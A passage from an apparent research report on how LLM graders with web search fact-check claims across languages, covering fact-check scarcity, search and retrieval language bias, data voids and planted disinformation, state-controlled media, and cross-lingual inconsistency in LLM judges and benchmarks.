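The articles are spread even more unevenly across languages. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed 214,646 fact-checks in 51 languages, published between January 2019 and April 2024. English accounts for 31.6% of them, Arabic for 13.7% and Spanish for 10.6%. The 15 largest languages together account for 93%. The other 36 share about 15,000 fact-checks, an average of about 420 each over more than five years. Just under 30% of the claims concern politics and government.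 If that share holds for the smaller languages, each averages about two political fact-checks a month.

The total number of fact-checks in a language can also overstate how many are available for any one country. About twenty countries share the Spanish fact-checks, and the ones about Spain don't help a grader check a claim about Paraguay's budget.

A country with a local fact-checker may still have nobody checking its politicians. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey of 141 organisations for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 24.1% said they focus mostly on non-political falsehoods circulating online. The share that checked any election or political claims fell from 95.6% to 87.6% in a year.

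AI systems can't reach some of the fact-checks that are online. In the same survey, 14.6% of organisations said they block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and another 22.6% weren't sure whether they do. If one of America's 61 projects blocks a crawler, a grader that relies on that crawler will probably find another article on the same claim, but if a country's only project blocks it, the grader loses all of that country's fact-checks.

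Fact-checking projects are also closing faster than new ones open. Ryan counted 10 new projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped, with the losses spread fairly evenly across the continents. About three-quarters of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey called their finances vulnerable or in crisis, and on average they got 34.3% of their revenue from Meta, which ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025. When a country's only fact-checker closes, its old articles may stay online for years, but nobody there will check new claims. A grader that did well on that country's claims in 2024 could therefore do worse in 2027, even if the model stays the same.

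Evidence can be available even where fact-checks are scarce. Parliaments publish votes, statistical offices publish figures and newspapers report speeches. A grader that finds these pages can check a claim without an existing fact-check.

### Does search find the local press?

In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested web search on 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 involving nine countries: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, El Salvador, Haiti, Mexico, Peru and Venezuela. They turned each event into a question and sent it to three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo) and four language models with web search.

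The study asked each question as four kinds of user, combining two locations with two languages. A "local" asks from the country in its language, and a "tourist" asks from there in English. A "diaspora" user asks from the United States in the country's language, and a "foreigner" asks from the United States in English. Some systems were unavailable in some countries, which left 49,207 requests. For Haiti, the study used French as the local language, although nearly all Haitians speak Haitian Creole.

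One of the two measures is the share of domestic news. For each response, the researchers calculated the fraction of news outlets from the country where the event happened, then averaged these fractions. A response with one domestic outlet out of four counts as 25% and has the same weight as a response with twenty outlets.

Of the news that local users got from the search engines, 41.3% was domestic, and the share was lower for every language model. The table shows each model's difference from the search engine average in percentage points.

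| User | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Grok 3 | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | −3.6 | −9.2 | −9.5 | −11.6 |
| Diaspora | +1.5 | −4.1 | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| Tourist | +5.9 | +1.0 | −7.6 | −3.7 |
| Foreigner | +3.4 | −0.4 | −2.3 | +1.8 |

Three of these differences could be chance: GPT-4o mini's for diaspora users and Claude's for tourists and foreigners.

The largest losses are for local users, in the first row, but a grader is seldom a local user. A grader running on an American server searches as a foreigner, or as a diaspora user if it writes its queries in Spanish or Portuguese. In those rows the differences are small and go in both directions. The bigger worry for an evaluator is that the share of domestic news is low for most of these countries with both the models and the search engines. Even for local users, only Brazil and Argentina averaged more than 50% domestic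 news. The share generally rose with the number of websites registered under a country's own domain, such as ".br" for Brazil, so countries with few websites tend to have their news covered mostly by foreign sources in the results.

The other measure, the effective number of outlets, shows how often a system returns to the same few sources. It is based on the chance that an outlet drawn at random from one response matches an outlet drawn at random from another. If one response lists four outlets, the other lists five and they have two in common, that chance is 2 in 20, or 10%. Kerche and colleagues averaged this chance over all pairs of responses and divided 1 by the result. If the average is 10%, the effective number is 10, and the responses overlap as much as if the system drew evenly from a pool of ten outlets.

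For local users asking about events in one country, the effective number of outlets was 16 for GPT-4o mini and 18 for Perplexity, compared with 24 for Google and 54 for Bing. Claude (29) and Grok (42) drew on a wider range than Google. For foreign users, all four language models had effective numbers between 12 and 45, while the search engines had between 80 and 87. A grader that searches in English from the United States is therefore likely to draw on far fewer outlets than a person who types the same question into Google.

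These results may be out of date. Three of the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and two of those are small and cheap. A current grader runs many more searches per claim, which could bring in more local outlets or return the same international ones each time.

Kerche and colleagues also measured which sources the systems used, not whether the answers were correct, and a foreign source is sometimes the better one. For example, one question asks who had pushed for Venezuela's release of a US Air Force veteran, according to the veteran's family. The first six sources Grok cited were five American outlets and an Indian one, so none counts as domestic. But the family was American and was speaking to the American press. The same list would be a bad sign for a question about a Venezuelan state budget.

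### Does search favour English pages?

A grader reads only the pages that a retriever ranks near the top. Many retrievers turn the query and each page into lists of numbers and rank the pages by how close their numbers are to the query's. Pages with the same content in different languages should rank about equally, but they often don't.

*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) measures how a page's language affects its search rank. It compares the rank of a page in another language before and after the page is translated into the query's language. If the page rises after translation, its original language had lowered its rank. By this measure, English was among the most favored languages, often ahead of the query's own language, probably because retrievers are trained mostly on English text. For a query in Polish, a news agency's two-paragraph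 summary in English could outrank a full report in a Polish newspaper.

Models also favor English after retrieval, when they choose which document to cite. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) tested models with one relevant and one irrelevant document. Compared with when both were in English, models chose the relevant document less accurately when only the irrelevant one was in English, and more accurately when only the relevant one was. A grader can therefore cite an English page on the wrong subject, such as one about the US Senate, instead of the right page in Polish.

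Some preference for the query's language is reasonable. *MLAIRE* (2026) notes that people usually want results in the language they searched in, and that models answer a non-English question less accurately from an English passage than from a passage with the same meaning in the question's language. The earlier finding by Lu and colleagues that models read English documents best is consistent with this, because their questions were also in English. Models seem to do best when the question and the evidence share a language.

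A retriever that favours English makes it harder for a grader to check claims in Polish, because it ranks pages with local detail lower and replaces them with English pages, which the model uses less well when the query is in Polish. Translating the claim into English removes this mismatch, but the grader can then confirm only what somebody has written about Poland in English. Searching in both languages is a compromise, but the grader then has to choose between the results and may again favour the English ones.

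Retrievers also favour certain subjects. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2026) studied how well retrievers match a social media post to an existing fact-check. For 1,239 posts from a multilingual collection, each paired with the right fact-check, the better of two retrievers ranked that fact-check first only 38.8% of the time, but in the top 20 88.5% of the time.

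DeVerna and colleagues had much more success, finding the right PolitiFact summary among the first three results for 96% of claims. But they searched with PolitiFact's exact wording of each claim, in a database that held one organisation's work in one language. A grader looking for a Slovak fact-check of a chatbot's English claim has a task more like the one Vykopal and colleagues set.

Their retriever returned some fact-checks far too often, which they call retrieval bias. Claims about COVID-19 and vaccines made up 23.0% of the posts but 49.5% of the fact-checks retrieved, while politics made up 22.4% of the posts and only 8.7% of the fact-checks. The collection may contain a great deal about COVID-19, which would explain some of the skew. Other errors were unrelated to subject matter, such as a stray fragment of website code that ranked first for 12 different posts, more than any other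 item.

Wrong matches are hard to catch because their similarity scores were often as high as those of the right ones. A grader that finds nothing can leave the claim undecided, but one that finds a fact-check of a similar claim (about last year's pension bill instead of this year's, say) may wrongly copy its verdict. A second model can filter the candidates for relevance, but how much this helps depends heavily on the model. Qwen3 8B raised the share of posts whose first match was correct to 63.1%, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size, left it at 38.9%.

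### Data voids and planted pages

Besides finding too little evidence or the wrong evidence, a search can return pages written to mislead. This happens most easily in a data void, a topic with so few reliable pages that poor or planted ones rank high. A false story about the US president has to compete with thousands of news reports, while one about the mayor of a small Moldovan town may appear only on the three websites whose writers invented it.

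A grader is particularly vulnerable to this problem because it searches for the claim it is checking. If the claim is false, the closest matches are likely to be pages that repeat it. In the United States, a fact-checker's article would usually match as well. Where no fact-checker has written about the claim, every result on the first screen may repeat it, and a grader that counts the sources repeating a claim will rate it as well supported.

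The best-known case of planting false stories on a large scale is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, which raised the suspicion that they are meant to influence search engines and language models. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time.

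A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year disputed the explanation. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. Most of these references came in answers to questions about specific false claims that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, explain the references better than a successful campaign to manipulate the models.

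The two percentages are far apart partly because the tests used different kinds of questions. NewsGuard chose stories that the network was known to have spread, which is a fair way to test the worst case but a poor guide to ordinary questions. The 5% from Alyukov and colleagues is a rough figure because their test was small. The worst case is not so unusual for a grader, which is used to check specific false claims.

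The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation based in London, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. It reported in October 2025 that about 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, and that the share was higher when the question assumed something favourable to Russia. All five languages have many speakers and a strong press. Reliable coverage is likely to be scarcer for local politics in Moldova or Armenia, where Russia has at least as much reason to plant stories.

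The two explanations call for different remedies. If planted pages succeed because there are so many of them, an evaluator can solve most of the problem by blocking the network's domains. If they succeed because there is nothing else to find, blocking them leaves the grader with an empty search. That is still an improvement if the grader treats the empty search as "not enough evidence" and not as a refutation. But the claim remains unchecked, and the evaluator has to block new domains whenever the owners register them. Giving the grader good local sources to search is a more lasting remedy.

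### What can a grader trust where the government controls the news?

In some countries, the misleading pages come from the largest newspapers and broadcasters, which the government owns or influences. These outlets have the usual signs of a reliable source, such as size, age, a professional website and frequent citation by others.

Counting sources doesn't help either, because many outlets may have one owner. In Hungary in 2018, owners friendly to the government handed more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation. A grader that found the same story in thirty of them would have found one source. Kerche and colleagues' effective number of outlets has the same weakness, since it treats every outlet as separate. Their other measure, the share of domestic news, can also mislead. A higher share is welcome in Argentina, but in Venezuela it might just mean more of the government's version.

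Independent fact-checkers are scarce in such places. Stencel and Ryan list eight countries with only one fact-checking organisation among those where Reporters Without Borders rated press freedom conditions "very serious" in 2024, including Belarus, Cuba, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Fact-checkers there can also face threats. Ryan reports that Rosie Pioth, who founded Fact-Check Congo, had to leave the Republic of the Congo after publishing an investigation into a 1982 airport bombing.

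Political pressure can affect what search finds in democracies too. According to Stencel and Ryan, conservative politicians in South Korea pressed Naver, the country's leading search engine, to stop funding a university fact-checking project in 2023. Naver withdrew the money and cut off the project's access to its audience. The fact-checks still existed, but Naver users became less likely to see them.

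A simple ban on state-aligned media would deprive a grader of a lot of good evidence. A state news agency is a reliable source for what the president announced, and usually for the date of a decree or the name of a new minister. It is a poor source for whether the announced hospital exists or whether the police fired first. Its reliability depends on whether the government would gain from a false report. An article saying that inflation has doubled is therefore stronger evidence in a state newspaper than in an opposition one.

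For claims that the government has a reason to distort, the grader needs at least one source the government doesn't control, such as a foreign news agency, an international organisation, court records or a newspaper run by exiles. None of these is neutral by default. Exiled journalists often oppose the government and can't visit the places they write about, and foreign agencies may have no reporter in the country. If an exile newspaper and a state broadcaster contradict each other and nobody else has covered the event, "not enough evidence" is the right verdict, however many pages support the government's account.

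Counting undecided claims as false favors the government over the opposition. The government's true claims are easy to confirm because ministries and friendly newspapers publish many of them, while the opposition's true claims may barely appear online. If each side makes 100 true claims, and the grader confirms 80 of the government's and 40 of the opposition's and leaves the rest undecided, an evaluator using this rule will report that the opposition is right half as often as the government, even though neither side made a false claim. Reporting the undecided share separately for each side would at least expose the problem.

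## Does the language alone change the verdict?

Language alone changes the verdicts of most models that researchers have tested, though the effect is now small in the best ones. In a 2025 test, Llama 3.3 gave different verdicts on the same correct answer in about 30% of comparisons between two languages. GPT-6.1, tested in late 2026, departed from its English verdict about 2% of the time when the same exam questions appeared in another language. Identical answers also scored about half a point higher in Hindi than in English on a five-point scale.

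The experiments below change the language of a claim while keeping its content the same, or nearly the same. Tests on real claims can't clearly isolate the effect of language, because claims from different regions also differ in subject and difficulty.

### Reading evidence in Greek and Romanian

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 190 claims in each of four languages. The claims come from EuroVerdict, a collection of claims judged by European fact-checkers. The models received the fact-checkers' own article on each claim, so they didn't have to search for evidence. Another model had already removed the sentences that gave away the verdict. The two tested models then classified each claim as "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

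| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Llama's accuracy drops 62 points from English to Romanian, but language isn't the only possible cause, because the claims differ across the four languages. None of the claims is labelled "supported", and the share labelled "refuted" ranges from 57% in German to 95% in English. According to the paper, accuracy largely reflects how often a model answers "refuted", so the figures don't separate wrong verdicts from claims left undecided.

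The translated rows are better evidence because they use the same claims as the rows above them. Translation raised Llama's accuracy by 39 points in Greek and 33 in Romanian, closing 71% and 53% of the gap with its English score. Qwen gained only 4 and 8 points, about a third of a much smaller gap. The paper attributes part of the remaining gap to meaning lost in translation, but the English claims may have been easier.

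The study also damaged the articles in four ways: deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, swapping in unrelated sentences, and changing details in the most similar sentences. Each had a milder version, affecting 40% of the relevant sentences, and a more severe one, affecting 70%. Changing details did the most harm, cutting Llama's English accuracy from 80% to 22% in the milder version and 17% in the more severe one. By comparison, the milder version of deleting the most similar sentences lowered it to 56%. Swapping in unrelated sentences did the least harm, and in German the milder version lowered Llama's accuracy by less than four points.

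According to the paper, the gap in points between high- and low-resource languages widens as the damage to the evidence gets worse. That can't be true of Llama's results with altered details. With intact articles, Llama's accuracy was 62 points higher in English than in Romanian. With the most severe changes, its English accuracy was only 17%, about the same as its Romanian accuracy with intact articles, so English could lead by at most 17 points.

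### Explanations that look better than the verdicts

Two larger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, then judged the fact-checkers' explanations. They gave 1 to 5 points on each of five criteria, for a total of 5 to 25: political bias, sociocultural bias, linguistic bias, logic and use of evidence. When altered details cut Llama's English accuracy from 80% to 17%, the average total DeepSeek gave its explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5. Llama was now getting about five claims in six wrong, but an evaluator who saw only these totals would think it had become somewhat worse.

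The totals hide the failure mainly because of what the judges were asked to score. Three of the five criteria concern bias, and a wrong verdict can be unbiased. The judges were also told to assess how well the model used its evidence, not to recheck the claim, so a model that faithfully follows a doctored article deserves a decent score under those instructions. The study's author rated the explanations for 15 English claims by hand, and those totals also fell slowly, from 17.7 to 13.3, compared with 19.3 to 15.8 for DeepSeek. A better judge using the same criteria would therefore not help much.

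DeepSeek's totals also depend more on language than on accuracy. Llama lost about as much accuracy going from English to Romanian as it did when details were altered in English, but the total DeepSeek gave its explanations fell nearly twice as far with the change of language, from 19.0 to 12.8. When translation raised Llama's Romanian accuracy from 18% to 51%, DeepSeek's average score for logic rose only from 2.5 to 2.6. Having a second model rate explanations is therefore a poor way to test whether a grader still works in another language.

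### Which step fails first?

The EuroVerdict test covers only reading, the last step before the verdict. *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole process in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. The researchers had GPT-4 and Gemini Pro write biographies in each language and hired native speakers to check them fact by fact. The models are now old and the biographies differ between languages, but the study is still useful because it measures each step separately.

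Errors begin at the first step, when the grader splits the text into single facts. GPT-4 made 0.08 errors per sentence in Spanish, 0.09 in Arabic and 0.14 in Bengali. GPT-3.5 made 0.25 in Spanish and 0.58 in Bengali, where it often produced claims that the text didn't contain.

Performance dropped more sharply at the next step, finding the right passage. Vu and colleagues translated English facts and reference texts into other languages and checked whether a multilingual search tool found the passage that an English tool had ranked first. That passage was among the multilingual tool's top five results 85% of the time in Spanish, 81% in Arabic and 52% in Bengali.

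The reference source caused the largest loss. Native speakers limited to one Wikipedia article in their own language reached the same verdict as native speakers with the whole internet on 90% to 92% of Spanish facts, but on only 63% to 74% of Bengali facts. The Bengali group could read the language, so the problem was information missing from the articles.

Gemini Pro judged 55% to 61% of facts correctly when it relied on passages from one Bengali Wikipedia article. With Google search, it judged 87% to 88% correctly, about the same as in Spanish (83% to 90%). Small differences mean little with only 32 biographies per language, but the Bengali improvement is far too large to be noise. It also fits Lu and colleagues' finding that agents lose more accuracy in other languages when they have to search than when they only have to read.

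Most of the Bengali errors were true facts that the grader failed to confirm. These unconfirmed true facts made up 39% of all facts in Gemini's Bengali biographies when the grader used Wikipedia and 10% when it used Google. But in Gemini's Arabic biographies, switching to Google raised the share of facts that were false but accepted from 4.4% to 11.5%, and the grader's overall accuracy barely improved, from 77.9% to 80.3%.

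### The same answers in up to 25 languages

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested whether a grader that has everything it needs still changes its verdict with the language. They gave five models correct answers to the same questions in different languages. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, which its developers trained for multilingual use. The five tasks together cover 25 languages, though no single task covers them all.

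Fu and Liu treated each language version as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. They report an average of about 0.3, which later papers often cite as evidence that multilingual judges are unreliable. The individual values in their results average lower, at 0.24 when the models answered "correct" or "incorrect" and 0.17 when they graded from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages over the five models.

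| Task | Kappa, correct or incorrect | Kappa, grades 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Dialogue | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Translation and mathematics lower the average. Fu and Liu suspect that a model judges inconsistently when it is weak at the task, which would explain why Aya Expanse did poorly on mathematics despite its multilingual training. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Consistency also varied by language. In reading comprehension, kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61, while in mathematics Llama's kappa between English and Telugu was 0.002, which is no better than chance.

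However, kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so a kappa of 0.3 doesn't mean that a judge agrees with itself 30% of the time. The formula is κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is the share of verdicts that match between two languages and Pₑ is the share that would match by chance. Every answer in this test was correct, so a good judge accepts nearly all of them. Nearly all of its verdicts would therefore match by chance, which leaves little room for further agreement.

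Kappa can be misleading, because a judge with a much lower kappa may change its verdict between languages far less often. On reading comprehension, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers, so its verdicts in two languages would match by chance about 95.5% of the time (0.977² + 0.023²). Its kappa was 0.14, which implies that the verdicts actually matched in about 96.1% of comparisons. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on summaries. It accepted only 65.6% of those, and the same calculation gives a match in about 79% of comparisons.

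Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found the same problem when they scored human-written reference answers. Kappa fell towards zero although the raw scores largely agreed, and they call the low kappa an artefact of the statistic.

Some of the inconsistency is still real. Llama 3.3 accepted 79% of the reading comprehension answers with a kappa of 0.07, so its verdicts matched across languages in only about 69% of comparisons. Fu and Liu were right that some judges depend heavily on the language, but their average exaggerates the problem for judges that accept nearly everything. Because every answer was correct, their test couldn't show whether a judge accepts more wrong answers in some languages than in others.

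### Newer judges and wrong answers

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same researchers, includes wrong answers. It uses 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages, pairing each question once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. It tests GPT-6.1, the smaller Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a cheap model that returns a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. Balanced accuracy, in the table, is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

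| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Same verdict as in English | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 96.1% | 97.8% | 0.95 |
| Jev | 89.6% | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.9% | 85.7% | 0.63 |

GPT-6.1 gives nearly the same verdicts regardless of language. The rise in kappa from about 0.3 to 0.95 overstates the progress because this test has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which lowers chance agreement to about 50% and so raises kappa. In raw agreement, GPT-4o's verdicts in the older study matched in about 91% of comparisons on reading comprehension and 80% on mathematics, while GPT-6.1's matched in about 97%. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it still suggests a large improvement.

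The cheaper judges got worse in low-resource languages, and they made opposite kinds of errors. When the same question and answer moved from English to a low-resource language, Jev went from right to wrong in 10.5% of cases and from wrong to right in 1.4%. In most of the new errors, Jev accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English. This happened with 8.3% of all answers, compared with 1.0% for GPT-6.1. Qwen's new errors were mostly rejections of correct answers that it had accepted in English. An evaluator using Jev would overestimate a chatbot's accuracy in these languages, while one using Qwen would be more likely to underestimate it.

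A language's resource level is also only a rough guide to how often the verdict will change. The dataset classifies both Yoruba and Albanian as low-resource, but Jev gave the same verdict as in English 77.5% of the time in Yoruba and 96.8% in Albanian. Evaluators may still be tempted to use Jev because a thousand of these judgments cost about 3 cents, compared with 82 cents with GPT-6.1.

A judge can be consistent across languages and still be wrong in all of them. Exam questions test what a model remembers, but a web-search grader has to decide whether a page supports a statement, which is the task that matters most for fact-checking. Liu and colleagues included a test much closer to that task, in which judges decided whether retrieved passages supported a sentence and whether the sentence was relevant to the question. Across five languages, GPT-6.1, the strongest judge, had a balanced accuracy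 of 73.5% (guessing would give 50%), no better than Qwen's 74.1%. Debatable human labels may explain part of the shortfall.

### Identical answers, different scores

Many evaluations use scores instead of verdicts, and scores can shift with the language even when the judge always picks the better of two answers. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had eight models score the same answers in 23 languages. Professional translators produced the non-English versions. Four of the models were ordinary language models instructed to score each answer from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which developers train to score chatbot answers, usually to train a chatbot on those scores.

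All eight judges gave significantly different scores in different languages. The four ordinary models gave an average of 3.71 in Hindi, 3.51 in Greek and 3.50 in Persian, compared with 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. This is surprising because models are usually better at Italian than at Hindi. For the reward models, the correlation between a language's average score and its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, was −0.81, so answers in languages with less text online tended to score higher. Zhou and colleagues scored the worse answer from each pair in their dataset, so the high scores went to answers that people had rejected.

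"Lower-resource" is relative here. All 23 languages in the study, including Hindi, Greek and Hebrew, have far more text online than Igbo or Yoruba. The study therefore can't show how large the bias is for languages like those two, where it would be most worrying.

The usual check on a judge is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge gives the better answer the higher score. It misses a bias for or against a whole language. If a judge adds half a point to every answer in Hindi, both answers in a Hindi pair gain the same amount and the better one still scores higher.

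The extra half point matters once an evaluator sets a pass mark. In the invented example below, a judge scores five answers for safety and gives each one 0.5 more when it is in Hindi. The evaluator counts a score of 3.5 or more as safe. People who read both languages would call only answers D and E safe.

| Answer | Score in English | Score in Hindi | Result at a pass mark of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
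| A | 2.4 | 2.9 | Fails in both |
| B | 3.1 | 3.6 | Passes only in Hindi |
| C | 3.3 | 3.8 | Passes only in Hindi |
| D | 3.9 | 4.4 | Passes in both |
| E | 4.4 | 4.9 | Passes in both |
| Share passed | 40% | 80% | |

The judge ranks the answers in the same order in both languages, so its pairwise accuracy is perfect. But the evaluator would report that the chatbot gives safe answers twice as often in Hindi as in English, even though the answers are identical. If a company used the same pass mark to filter answers, it would block B and C for English speakers and show them to Hindi speakers. The same arithmetic creates a false quality gap when the scores measure quality instead of safety.

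The bias can also hide a real gap. If the chatbot's Hindi answers were truly half a point worse than its English ones, the generous judge would give both the same score.

The pass rate changes more when more answers score near the pass mark. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the pass mark is the English average, adding half a point to every score raises the pass rate from 50% to 69%. Zhou and colleagues found that the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest pass rates was 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 30 to 33 points for Qwen3-32B and up to 43 points for the reward models. Neither GPT-4.1 mini nor Qwen3-32B is among today's strongest models, and nobody seems to have repeated this test with GPT-6.1.

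One reward model picked the safer answer in 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs. But with the same pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

### Why would an unfamiliar language score higher?

Zhou and colleagues suspected that models are more lenient when they are less certain what a good answer looks like. They measured how unexpected the text was to each reward model's underlying language model. Languages with more unexpected text did get higher scores, but language still predicted the score after they accounted for this. Within a single language, more unexpected answers sometimes scored lower. Uncertainty therefore explains at most part of the difference in scores between languages.

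A simple correction is to subtract each language's average surplus from its scores. For the reward models, this reduced the average gap in pass rates from 33.4 to 11.6 points. Some of the gap remains because the bias differs from answer to answer and scores are more spread out in some languages than in others. The correction is safe only if the surplus is measured on identical answers in every language. If it is measured on a chatbot's ordinary output, the correction also removes any real difference in quality.

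Judges aren't always more generous in lower-resource languages. Qwen3.8-27B rejected more correct answers in those languages, and a judge in an earlier study accepted fewer answers than human raters did in Hindi, the language with the highest scores here. Judges may well err differently when they give a general quality score than when they give a true-or-false verdict. An evaluator can't know in advance whether low-resource scores will be too high or too low, so assuming they are too high could make the results worse.

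Zhou and colleagues translated the instructions for their four ordinary judges along with the answers, so the language of the instructions could also have affected the scores. Their language probably isn't the main cause, because the reward models showed the same pattern without any scoring instructions.

For some judges, though, translated instructions make a large difference. Mehrabi and colleagues tested four judges in 27 languages. On identical answers, translating the instructions raised the average score that Google's Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so bad translations may explain part of the difference. But Jev's accuracy was 89.4% with English instructions and 89.2% with translated ones. English instructions are the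 simpler default, and an evaluator who translates them should check the judge again.

### Do rankings hold up better than scores?

If language shifts every score by a similar amount, an evaluator could still trust a judge's ranking of several chatbots. Chung and Freienthal (2026) report in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* that the ranking can change too. Six models wrote customer-support conversations in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, with the same settings for the industry and the customer's problem. GPT-5 mini scored 100 conversations per model in each language, and the researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting rankings. Tau is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.

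For grammar, readability and fluency, tau was at least 0.70 between any two of the three languages. For coherence, meaning whether the conversation makes sense as a whole, tau was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. The paper concludes that judges can't assess coherence in a new language without calibration.

The coherence result is doubtful because the paper's own average scores put the six models in almost the same order in all three languages. Tau calculated from those averages is above 0.8 for every pair of languages. The top two models also differ by at most 0.02 points, so a change in their order would mean nothing.

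The paper's stronger evidence comes from a test in which the judge had to infer the original settings from the conversation. GPT-4.1 mini's conversations scored 0.62 in Estonian and 0.34 in Finnish, while Llama 3.3 70B's scored 0.36 and 0.62, so the ranking of the two models reversed. The judge may not have caused this reversal, because each model wrote new conversations in each language, and some models may have followed their settings better in one language than in another.

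### Who checks the judges?

Researchers would find most of these problems if they compared their judges with people in every language they evaluate, but few do. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* searched the titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, as it stood in November 2025. Of 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, 49 also mentioned multilingual or low-resource settings, and 33 of those (5% of the 650) used a model to evaluate text. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search would miss a paper that named only a specific language, such as Estonian.

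Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language. That is a lenient standard, since it counts a team that built a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers didn't check the judge at all, and three of these judged text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. The remaining two, one of them by Fu and Liu, checked only whether the judge was consistent. Nearly half of the 33 papers used judges from a single model family, so they couldn't have noticed two judges from different families erring in opposite directions.

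Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba were the only languages from sub-Saharan Africa in the 33 papers. Mehrabi and colleagues have since compared four judges with human ratings of about 12,500 translations involving African languages. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.46, depending on the judge and the instructions, which is too weak to rely on the judges for individual translations. They had no human ratings for summaries, question answering or mathematics in these languages.

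## What do multilingual factuality benchmarks test, and what do they leave out?

Most multilingual factuality benchmarks test a model's recall of facts or its ability to interpret evidence it is given. A web-search grader has to find the evidence itself. CommunityFact, from May 2026, comes closest to testing this, because models search the web for evidence on recent, mostly political claims. But it covers only five languages and doesn't record which country a claim is about.

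Recall benchmarks ask short factual questions. The best known is SimpleQA, a set of English questions that OpenAI released in October 2024. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) audited all 4,326 questions in the set. Chinese SimpleQA has 3,000 questions in the same format, and *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 11 languages. An LLM judge scores the answers, but it is given the correct answer and only has to decide whether the two match. Doing this well is weak evidence that the judge could have found the correct answer on its own.

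In a verification benchmark, a system receives a claim with some evidence and must give a verdict. *X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) is an early one in 25 languages, and *AfrIFact* covers ten African languages and English. CheckThat!, a yearly competition for fact-checking systems, also supplies evidence for verdicts. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round.

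Open-search benchmarks leave the model to find its own evidence. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) takes its claims from Community Notes, the corrections volunteers write for misleading posts on X.

| Benchmark | Languages | Countries | Political content | Origin of labels | Native or translated | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | English | 8.4% of questions on the Global South | 15.6% | Question writers | Native | No |
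| MSQA | 11 | Not broken down | No such category | Native speakers | Native | Side test only |
| X-FACT | 25, none English | Those of the fact-checkers | Not broken down | Professional fact-checkers | Native | No, results supplied |
| *AfrIFact* | 10 African, English | Mostly African, in the native half | Some, in the native half | Annotators | Half translated | No, documents supplied |
| CheckThat! 2026, numerical claims | Arabic, English, Spanish | Not broken down | Not broken down | Fact-checking websites | Native | No, evidence supplied |
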